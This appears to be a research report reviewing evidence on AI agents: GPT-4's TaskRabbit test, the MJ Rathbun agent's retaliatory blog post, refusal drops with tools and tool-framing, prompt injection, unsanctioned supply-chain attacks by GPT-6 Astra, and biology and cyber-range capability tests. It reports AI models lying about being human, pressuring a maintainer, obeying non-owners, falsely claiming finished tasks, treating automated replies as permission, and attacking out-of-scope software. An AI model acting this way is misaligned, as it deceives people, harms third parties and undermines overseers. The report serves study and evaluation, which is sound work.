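No published experiment appears to have measured what real people believed or did after an agent found them, contacted them unasked and ran a campaign by itself. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically, because asking for consent in advance would remove the unsolicited contact it was meant to test. Real influence operations are run without that consent, and an Anthropic employee quoted in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) says that authoritarian states already use AI for them.

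## Demonstrations of models directing people

Changing what people believe is different from getting them to do a particular job. The evidence that a model can direct people comes from individual cases. Researchers arranged some of these cases, while others were unplanned and happened in public.

### The TaskRabbit test

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, news sites reported that the model had hired a person and lied to him. In Boing Boing's typical account, *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023), GPT-4 cannot solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, it makes up an excuse.

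This exchange took place, but the short excerpt in circulation left out most of the set-up. The full record is in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, written by the testing team that later became METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. They wrote in the prompt that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account requires solving a CAPTCHA, so the team explicitly told the model to hire a human to open the account and share the login details.

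The idea of hiring somebody came from the researchers, who also gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out the card and the assigned task, which few readers of the news stories probably knew about. GPT-4 could not browse the web itself. It wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out, described the resulting page in text, and was lenient when a command was unclear.

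Within these limits, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from a list and told him what to do. The worker soon reported that the account was ready. When the model tried to log in to check, the site showed another CAPTCHA. The model planned to delegate this one to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot, and he replied with the answer.

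The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, with a laughing emoji, only after the site demanded a second CAPTCHA. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and GPT-4 gave him a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, plausibly because consulting a person took so long. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

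Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) correct the popular account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research. They describe "heavy human scaffolding" but point out that the lie was GPT-4's own choice. That is still the most interesting part of the test, because nobody had told the model to hide what it was. But one run with a researcher's hint cannot support their conclusion that it was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it." The lie may not even have been necessary, since the worker had already solved one CAPTCHA before he asked. It also hid only who was making the request, and the job description openly explained what 2Captcha was and what the worker had to do.

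### Shops, events and job boards

Later demonstrations gave agents more to do. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices, chatted with customers and could ask Andon Labs workers to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, and the model's email tool could not reach anybody outside the experiment. The shop lost money. The customers were real, but the model did not have to find or persuade its workers, because they had already agreed to help.

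In a less staged test in June 2025, the nonprofit Sage asked several agents to write a story and celebrate it with a hundred people. About two dozen people came to the event in a San Francisco park. The agents did much of the planning and publicity, but a human volunteer ran the event in person. Sage had also set the goal and was showing the agents' work online, so some of the people they reached were already curious about them. An unknown agent with a less appealing request would probably have drawn fewer people.

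Some job boards for agents are open to anyone. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, people offer to do errands and agents can hire them. The site handles both finding workers and paying them, which the researchers had to arrange for GPT-4. The workers also know that their employer may be software, so an agent does not need to pretend to be human. But a job posted on such a site is weak evidence that an agent is directing anyone, since the agent's owner may have decided what to post and how much to pay.

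### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on someone who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and helps decide which changes to accept. The agent, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes the post as retaliation.

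The project refused the agent's code because it requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he spent longer writing up the problem than he would have needed to solve it, so that a new programmer could learn from it. He believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. He did not accept it, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

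The post had more success with strangers. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an agent can win some support without convincing its target.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate agents with their own accounts. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to the owner's statement, which Shambaugh published in part, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The owner told it to schedule its own work and write a blog, and usually answered its questions in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont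 ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. After people objected, the owner told the agent to be more professional but left it running for six days.

An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. The published version describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right. The owner does not know when the line about standing down appeared, so the agent may have added it. The file contains no instruction to attack anybody or elaborate trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

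Nobody has been able to verify the owner's statement, but the agent's public activity supports part of it. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was operating the account, but it does not show who decided to post the attack, because the owner could have sent an instruction at any time. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

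Whether this was misuse or misalignment matters for preventing the next case. If the agent's owner was not paying attention, a confirmation step before publication would have stopped the agent, provided the owner read the draft and objected. An owner who wanted the attack would have approved it. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters less than many people suppose, since either way personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace, and this is true for the person attacked.

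The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Those quotations reached the public only because a reporter failed to check them, whereas the agent could publish its post without anyone's help.

### What directing people requires

To get people to carry out a plan, a model needs to reach them, give them a reason to help, hide the plan's purpose if they would object, check whether they did the work, and keep track of everything until the plan is finished.

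| Requirement | What a text-only model has | What tools add |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Its own user, when that user writes | Email, social media and job sites, through which it can reach strangers |
| Inducement | Arguments, praise and useful answers | A payment card, or a public blog that can damage someone's reputation |
| Concealment | False or incomplete statements to its user | Separate accounts, and a way to divide a job among people who never meet |
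| Checking | The user's word, or a photograph the user uploads | Direct access to accounts, delivery records or cameras |
| Continuity | Earlier text, if the user returns and the software supplies it again | Stored notes and scheduled tasks |

Concealment depends least on tools, since GPT-4's lie took only a sentence. But a text-only model has to hide a plan's purpose from the one person who would see every part of it. An agent can ask one stranger to rent a van and another to drive it, without telling either about the other.

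Agents can also pressure people instead of paying them. MJ Rathbun published a hostile post to try to make someone regret refusing it, and an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test runs of July 2026 also tried to make a maintainer regret refusing. A text-only model can write an equally hostile post, but someone else has to publish it.

Checking matters more as a plan gets longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each worker does an errand with probability a = 0.8 and otherwise falsely reports that it is done. If nobody checks, the chance that ten errands all get done is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Now suppose that the agent detects a share d = 0.9 of the failures and hires someone else each time. The chance that a given errand eventually gets done is

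a / (1 − (1 − a) · d),

or about 0.976, and the chance for all ten rises to about 78 percent. The calculation assumes that there is always another willing worker and enough time. GPT-4's expired CAPTCHA shows how easily time can run out when a fast program waits for a person. Checking is also easiest for digital work. An agent can test a password in seconds, but it may have only a photograph to show that somebody installed a machine correctly.

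Continuity has changed most since 2023. GPT-4's task took just over an hour, and partway through, the harness warned it that it was about to run out of room for text. MJ Rathbun could read its own files from earlier sessions, and scheduled tasks restarted it without a message from its owner. It therefore didn't need a human user to return to the conversation and remind it where they had stopped.

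In all these cases, people gave the model what it needed to act. The researchers opened GPT-4's TaskRabbit account and paid for its card, and MJ Rathbun's owner set up the computer it ran on. An agent that had to obtain these things itself would run into identity checks, of which a CAPTCHA is one of the weakest. But an owner who wants to cause harm can provide an account, money or a computer just as easily as a researcher can, and can also make the agent harder to monitor. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

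### From one case to a rate

A single success is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible. After the TaskRabbit test, nobody could maintain that a language model would never deceive a worker unless someone told it to. But the test cannot show how often a model would do so, and one published success may be the best of many attempts. If an agent succeeds in 5 percent of runs and researchers try 20 times, the chance that they get at least one success to publish is

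1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

At that stage, the Alignment Research Center was exploring abilities slightly beyond what models could do alone, not estimating a rate, so it let people help the model past small obstacles. This is a sensible way to look for future dangers, but it makes the result a poor measure of what GPT-4 could do at the time. In the center's later tests, people stepped in only to get past a model's refusals, not to help when it was stuck.

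Public incidents have a different selection problem, because an agent that accepts a refusal and moves on does not make the news. Matplotlib's maintainers receive many contributions written by AI, but without knowing how many agents had their code refused, nobody can estimate how common MJ Rathbun's reaction is. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. That is plausible because copying an agent is easy, but he infers it from a single agent that attacked one person and later published an apology.

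These cases also don't show whether people would carry out dangerous or illegal requests. People solved two puzzles, restocked a shop and came to a party in a park, all of which were legal and took little effort. Someone who will do that for a stranger may still refuse to handle a dangerous chemical or break into a building. Researchers could safely measure part of people's willingness to help by having agents recruit people for the same harmless errand many times, with a fixed budget and no hints, and counting how many agree, refuse, ask what the errand is for or report the request.

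## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse when it can act?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and companies that build products on these models add their own rules. Many safety tests check whether a model refuses by asking it a question and reading its reply. If a model that refuses in conversation would carry out the same request when given tools, those tests underestimate the risk from agents.

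### Paired comparisons

Researchers can look for such a difference by giving a model each request twice, once as a chatbot and once with tools, while keeping the request and the rules the same. Both conditions then contain equally difficult requests. Let n be the number of requests, b the number that the model refuses only in conversation, and c the number that it refuses only with tools. Its refusal rate falls by

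(b − c) / n.

In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, a model refuses 50 both in conversation and with tools, 30 only in conversation, 5 only with tools, and 15 in neither condition. Its refusal rate is 80 percent in conversation and 55 percent with tools, a difference of 25 points, but its response changes for 35 of the requests.

It is hard to compare a model with and without tools while keeping everything else the same, because the model with tools also reads their descriptions in its prompt. Before its first tool call, those descriptions are its only sign that its output will have effects. A drop in refusals may therefore come from the extra text, and could appear even if the tools did nothing.

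### Bank transfers over the limit

For *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. They generated 250 requests of five kinds and gave each to two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In one, the models had no tools. In another, they could make transfers, and the bank let forbidden ones through. In the third, they could make transfers, but the bank blocked forbidden ones.

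The table shows how often the models broke the rules. With tools, this includes attempts that the bank blocked. Without tools, it means giving advice that went against the rules, which Llama never did.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous (the transfer is called an internal adjustment) | 85% | 76% | 0% |
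| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a user asked the model to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the transfer limit. With tools, it made two transfers of $1,000 each, even though a rule forbade splitting transfers.

Differences as large as Llama's are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak evidence of how current products behave. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Both are open-weight models, and developers have since put much more work into training models to use tools.

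The two conditions also measure different things. A text-only model cannot transfer money, so it can do little except decline, and it can break the rules only by recommending something forbidden. A fairer control would show the text-only model the same list of tools and ask it to write the request it would send, without executing it.

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but their own results show violation rates of up to 18 percent for Mistral without tools. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools. Some of the violations may have been mistakes, since a model that adds up several amounts wrongly may not notice that the total is over the limit.

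The paper also argues that blocking forbidden actions hides how often a model attempts them. Yu and colleagues report that, for requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of cases and completed them in 41 percent, and they conclude that enforcement stopped about half. But the 41 percent comes from the condition in which the bank blocked nothing. Dividing the completed transfers by the total number of runs, with and without blocking, would give this figure, which is exactly half of 82. The general point doesn't depend on it, because an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions is safe only as long as those actions are blocked.

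### Harmful requests phrased as tool operations

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used 1,040 pairs of prompts covering 13 kinds of harm. One prompt in each pair asked for something harmful directly, and the other asked for the same thing as a series of tool operations, in a setting that presented the model as an agent.

| Model | Refused when asked directly | Refused as tool operations |
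|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

Refusal rates fell by between 10.9 and 40.2 percentage points. The share of harmful requests that GPT-OSS did not refuse rose from about 15 to 55 percent, while Claude's rose from about 19 to 30 percent.

This comparison is better matched than the bank experiment because researchers can judge refusals the same way in both conditions, and it covers newer models. But it measures the effect of wording, and anyone can type a request that looks like a series of tool operations into an ordinary chat window. The weakness matters more for agents because they regularly receive such requests and can carry them out. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task, so these figures don't measure how often models succeed in causing harm.

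### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Agents also take risks that nobody asked them to take. For example, an agent asked to free disk space might delete files without checking whether they matter. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 such cases and used each to test models in three ways.

When the researchers described the situation and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered correctly more than 98 percent of the time. When they showed the models a full record of what an agent had done, average accuracy fell to 78 percent. When they put the models in the agent's position just before the risky step, only 4.8 to 25.6 percent of the responses were completely safe, depending on the model.

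These last figures come from situations that agents handle badly, so they do not show how often agents take risks in ordinary work. Tang and colleagues started with 934 agent runs and kept only those in which an agent had already done something risky. Language models also simulated the tools and graded the results. In the question test, the correct answer was always yes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent. The same was true when the models judged full records, but their scores were lower. They evidently found a danger harder to recognise among the details of a real task than in a one-sentence summary.

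Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe actions from 9 to 54 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 18 to 55 percent. When a separate run of the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it, the rates rose to 72 and 80 percent. The models therefore had much of the knowledge needed to act safely but often failed to use it while working on the task.

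### Why refusals might weaken

One possible reason is that developers have done most of their safety training on conversations, as Tang and colleagues suggest. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions may not have learned to withhold harmful tool calls. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models, which fits this explanation if their extra training was in other skills. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink once developers extend safety training to agent tasks. OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests to agents more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

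A harmful project may also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) tested two agents designed for biological research and three general chatbots on ten kinds of biology question that are open to misuse. The agents refused none of their 20 requests, while the chatbots refused 23 of 30. The researchers think the agents may break a forbidden request into parts that each seem acceptable.

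They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation, and their comparison is not paired. They used the public versions of all five products and could not see the agents' hidden instructions or safeguards. Among the chatbots, ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each refused nine of the ten requests, while Grok 4.1 refused five, so the choice of model can greatly affect refusals even without an agent's harness.

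The ICML study indirectly supports the splitting explanation. Models complied with more than half of the requests involving fraud or discrimination, which an agent can carry out through a series of ordinary operations. They still refused most requests for hate speech, where the words themselves do the harm and splitting the task does not disguise it. But splitting cannot explain every violation in the bank experiment. In the condition where the bank blocked forbidden transfers, a model requested $2,000 in one transfer, which plainly broke the limit.

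Yu and colleagues also propose that tools increase the pressure to complete a task. A chatbot that explains why it can't help has still given a complete answer, while an agent that stops leaves the task unfinished. If training mostly rewarded finished tasks, an agent may tend to continue. This explanation doesn't fit well with the results for emergency requests, which should have created the most pressure but led to Llama's lowest violation rate. Perhaps their dramatic wording resembled the manipulative requests that models learn to refuse.

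Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the tools and changing one feature at a time. They could have a model write out and judge its whole plan before starting. If refusals returned to their level in conversation, splitting the task would be the likely cause. They could also give the model a tool for reporting that a task is impossible under the rules, and tell it that such a report counts as finishing the job. If that reduced violations, it would point to pressure to finish.

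### Attacks that nobody requested

An agent can also break rules while doing a legitimate task, where there is no harmful request to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people then install. AISI gave models cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked software outside the challenge.

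GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI ran GPT-5.5 fewer times than the others. Astra created false identities to deceive the simulated developers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more completed attacks.

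AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions cannot explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Developers want models to ask first, but asking protects nobody if no person reads the question and the harness lets the action proceed.

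AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the result does not describe the public version of Astra. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. The measured rate could be too high if the model thinks the targets are fictional, or too low if it recognises a safety test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Agents using other models had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's cyber tests in July.

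OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one test, a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The flagged cases included using a login credential to read private messages and changing a script to bypass a safeguard.

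Both sets of results can be right. Astra's 34 flags amount to about six in 10,000 tasks, averaged over work in which breaking a rule may rarely help. AISI used earlier incidents to build situations that might lead a model to attack. Its main figure counts completed attacks, so a more capable model will have a higher rate than a weaker one that starts attacks just as often. Even at OpenAI's low average, a million tasks would produce about 600 serious flags.

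Neither test had a text-only condition, so they cannot show whether tools make a model more inclined to break rules.

### Agents that obey strangers

A chatbot usually talks to one user at a time, while an agent with an email address gets messages from many people and must distinguish its owner from everyone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, the program that also ran MJ Rathbun, and gave them email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to break them.

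The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent tried to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

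The paper also lists some attacks that the agents resisted, including a request for help forging emails, an attempt to get an agent to tamper with data, and a prompt injection broadcast to several agents.

These cases do not show how often such failures occur, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and could try as often as they liked. There was also no text-only condition for comparison. Some of the failures, such as disabling the email program, would be impossible without tools, though a chatbot could still falsely claim to have deleted an email.

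The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. People started most of their actions and had to help them through much of the set-up. The scheduling software was unreliable for part of the study, which may have contributed, but Shapira and colleagues saw little change after fixing it. Most of the damage therefore came from agents doing what somebody had just asked, without confirming that the person had the right to ask.

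### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the instructions come from material that the agent reads as part of its work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is only a partial defence, because an injected instruction can look ordinary. For example, forwarding an invoice is fine if the user wants it forwarded, but it is theft if the instruction comes from a stranger's web page.

A model cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from ones injected through outside material, because it receives everything in one stream of text. Developers can mark where the outside material begins and train the model to treat it as information only. This makes the model less likely to follow an injected instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't, because the marking is also text that only influences the probabilities of the model's outputs.

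Prompt injection can also affect a text-only model if a user pastes in text containing the injected instructions. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to summarise a job application that contains hidden instructions to praise the candidate. The summary may be too favourable, and the employer may invite the wrong person to an interview. But if the chat window only displays the answer, the attacker can influence only what the employer reads. The attack cannot send the employer's files to anyone, and the employer can still check the summary against the application.

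Tools make such attacks easier to deliver and more damaging. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, points out that an agent takes input from several sources, including its user, its memory and its surroundings, and that attackers can exploit each one. An agent that searches the web may read dozens of pages that its user never sees. If one contains an injection, the agent can act on it before anybody notices.

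To steal private data in this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read the attacker's text, access the data and send something out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. For instance, a company could let one agent read unknown websites and another handle its customer records, with no automatic exchange between them. But many people want an agent because it can do all three, for example to read incoming emails, check a calendar and reply.

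An agent that saves an injected instruction in its notes may follow it again in later sessions, even after the page it came from is gone. The risk is greater if the agent can rewrite its own standing instructions, as OpenClaw agents can. An agent that sends messages to others may also spread the instruction to them.

OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. This comparison does not show how often attacks on Astra succeed, and no single percentage could, because the rate depends on which attacks testers try and how often they try them. If independent attempts each had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1 percent, the chance would still be about 10 percent, and an attacker can easily place the same text on many web pages. Real attempts are not independent,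 though, because copies of a model tend to respond alike. An average success rate over many different attacks can therefore hide one that nearly always succeeds.

Agents can also plant prompt injections themselves. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models did so in AISI's July tests.

Because training cannot rule these attacks out, much of the protection has to come from the harness. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the controls described in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of an agent's actions, but only six made clear at which points a person or a rule could stop an action before it took effect. The sample was not representative, and some developers may have unpublished controls.

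A record helps to reconstruct an injection afterwards, but it cannot reverse a payment or retract a message. If a model asks for approval at every step, people soon approve its requests without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend asking only when an action is hard to undo, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user.

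## How much tools and autonomy add to dangerous capability

A model that accepts a dangerous request may still fail to carry it out, and tools can reduce how often it fails. A search engine supplies facts that the model never learned or recalls unreliably. A programming environment does exact arithmetic, which a model can get wrong when it produces the answer token by token. Running a program also shows whether an approach worked, and a harness that keeps the model running lets it try another.

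Feedback of this kind matters most in tasks with many steps. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of 32 steps right. If it has to write out the whole solution in advance, the chance that every step is right is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. If it can see which steps failed and retry each of those once, its chance of getting each step right rises to 99 percent, and its chance of completing the whole task rises to 0.99³², or about 72 percent. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that has misunderstood a step may make the same mistake twice.

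Many tests of dangerous capabilities cover only agents, so they cannot measure how much the tools add. A recent biology test also evaluated the same models without tools.

### Design tasks in biology

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 current models 30 design tasks with potential for misuse. In each, the model proposed small changes to a protein. Nobody had to make the proteins, because the researchers could look up most of the proposals in existing laboratory measurements of 187,695 such changes. They hid these measurements from the models and used a computer estimate for the rest of the proposals.

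Let x be the effect of a proposed change, counted so that higher means riskier, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all the changes measured in the same experiment. The proposal then scores

z = (x − μ) / σ,

so an average change scores 0. The overall risk score averages z over each model's three best proposals per task, giving more weight to those the model was more confident about.

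The models scored 0.359 without tools. Consulting biological software and revising their proposals once raised the score by 0.048, and doing so up to four times raised it to 0.475. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of all measured changes rose only from 21.4 to 23.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for random choice. Wang and colleagues write that tools significantly amplify the risk, but the models achieved about three quarters of the final score without them.

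Some of the small gain may come from the extra chances to reconsider that models with tools had, rather than from the tools themselves. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by letting models revise their proposals without tools, but the results were too noisy to use.

The gains also varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 0.207 and Claude Opus 5 by 0.004, while two models got slightly worse. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, 0.47, but it refused 87 of its 90 requests, so that figure is based on very few answers. Models with lower initial scores tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.42). Wang and colleagues think the tools pull all models towards the same ceiling, but chance would produce some of this pattern too, since a model with unlucky first proposals has more room to improve.

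A tool can also give misleading results. In one task, one program's output had a correlation of about −0.8 with the measured risk, so following it meant choosing worse designs. Two models ended that task well below where they had started, although most models still improved.

A risky change to one protein is far from enough to make a weapon. Chan and colleagues point out that a highly dangerous organism would probably need several harmful properties at once. They also note that no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests confirming the design.

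### Agents compared with biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, all with tools, to experienced biologists who could program. The tasks were designing pieces of DNA, disguising DNA orders to get past suppliers' safety checks, and programming a laboratory robot. Excluding refusals, every model beat the median expert on every task. The experts had up to five hours per task but averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, and they made mistakes in both biology and programming. The models did best where published instructions exist and worst at getting past the safety checks, for which there is no published method.

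These scores compare agents with people but don't isolate what the tools contributed. A laboratory experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about the effect of feedback. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. A person told the model where the materials were, ran the programs and passed on any error messages. The first versions often contained errors, which the model consistently corrected after seeing the messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

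The model did better in the laboratory than in a simulation of the same task. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work in the simulation, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the person kept running each program until no errors remained.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests models on a longer project, with one planning task and eight steps to carry out. Each step comes with the correct answers to earlier ones, so an early mistake does not affect later results. Seven of the 15 models refused everything. Only Gemini 3 Pro completed every step at least once in ten tries, with success rates between 30 and 100 percent. The paper suggests estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the eight rates, which gives about 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

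Human experts matched or beat all the models at running the design software, but the best models were better than the experts at planning and at choosing among finished designs. Some models did not use the tools they had. On the software step, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 over all its runs but 0.97 over those in which it did not stop early. Its developer might improve it considerably just by training it to keep going. Most of the models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may already be more persistent.

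### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. AISI builds ranges in which the attacker has to get through each machine or weakness to reach the next. In most, the attacker starts with access to the network.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved a second range,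 Cooling Tower.

| Range | Results published | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
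| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A small improvement in reliability can have a large effect on a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its chance of finishing the attack from about 30% to 60%.

AISI also tracks progress on shorter cyber tasks, which it rates by how long an expert needs to complete them. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

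By then the test had few difficult tasks left. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. The doubling times are therefore good evidence of fast growth, but they don't reliably measure how long a task the newest models can complete.

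### A harder network

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network in which AISI planted weaknesses for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no route planted for the attacker. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

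Both Astra models solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every run that they completed. Twelve runs are too few to show that they would always succeed, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still win 12 times in a row in about one of 20 such tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built some of their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

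AISI set up the range incorrectly. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords for them. The result is therefore much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can break into one.

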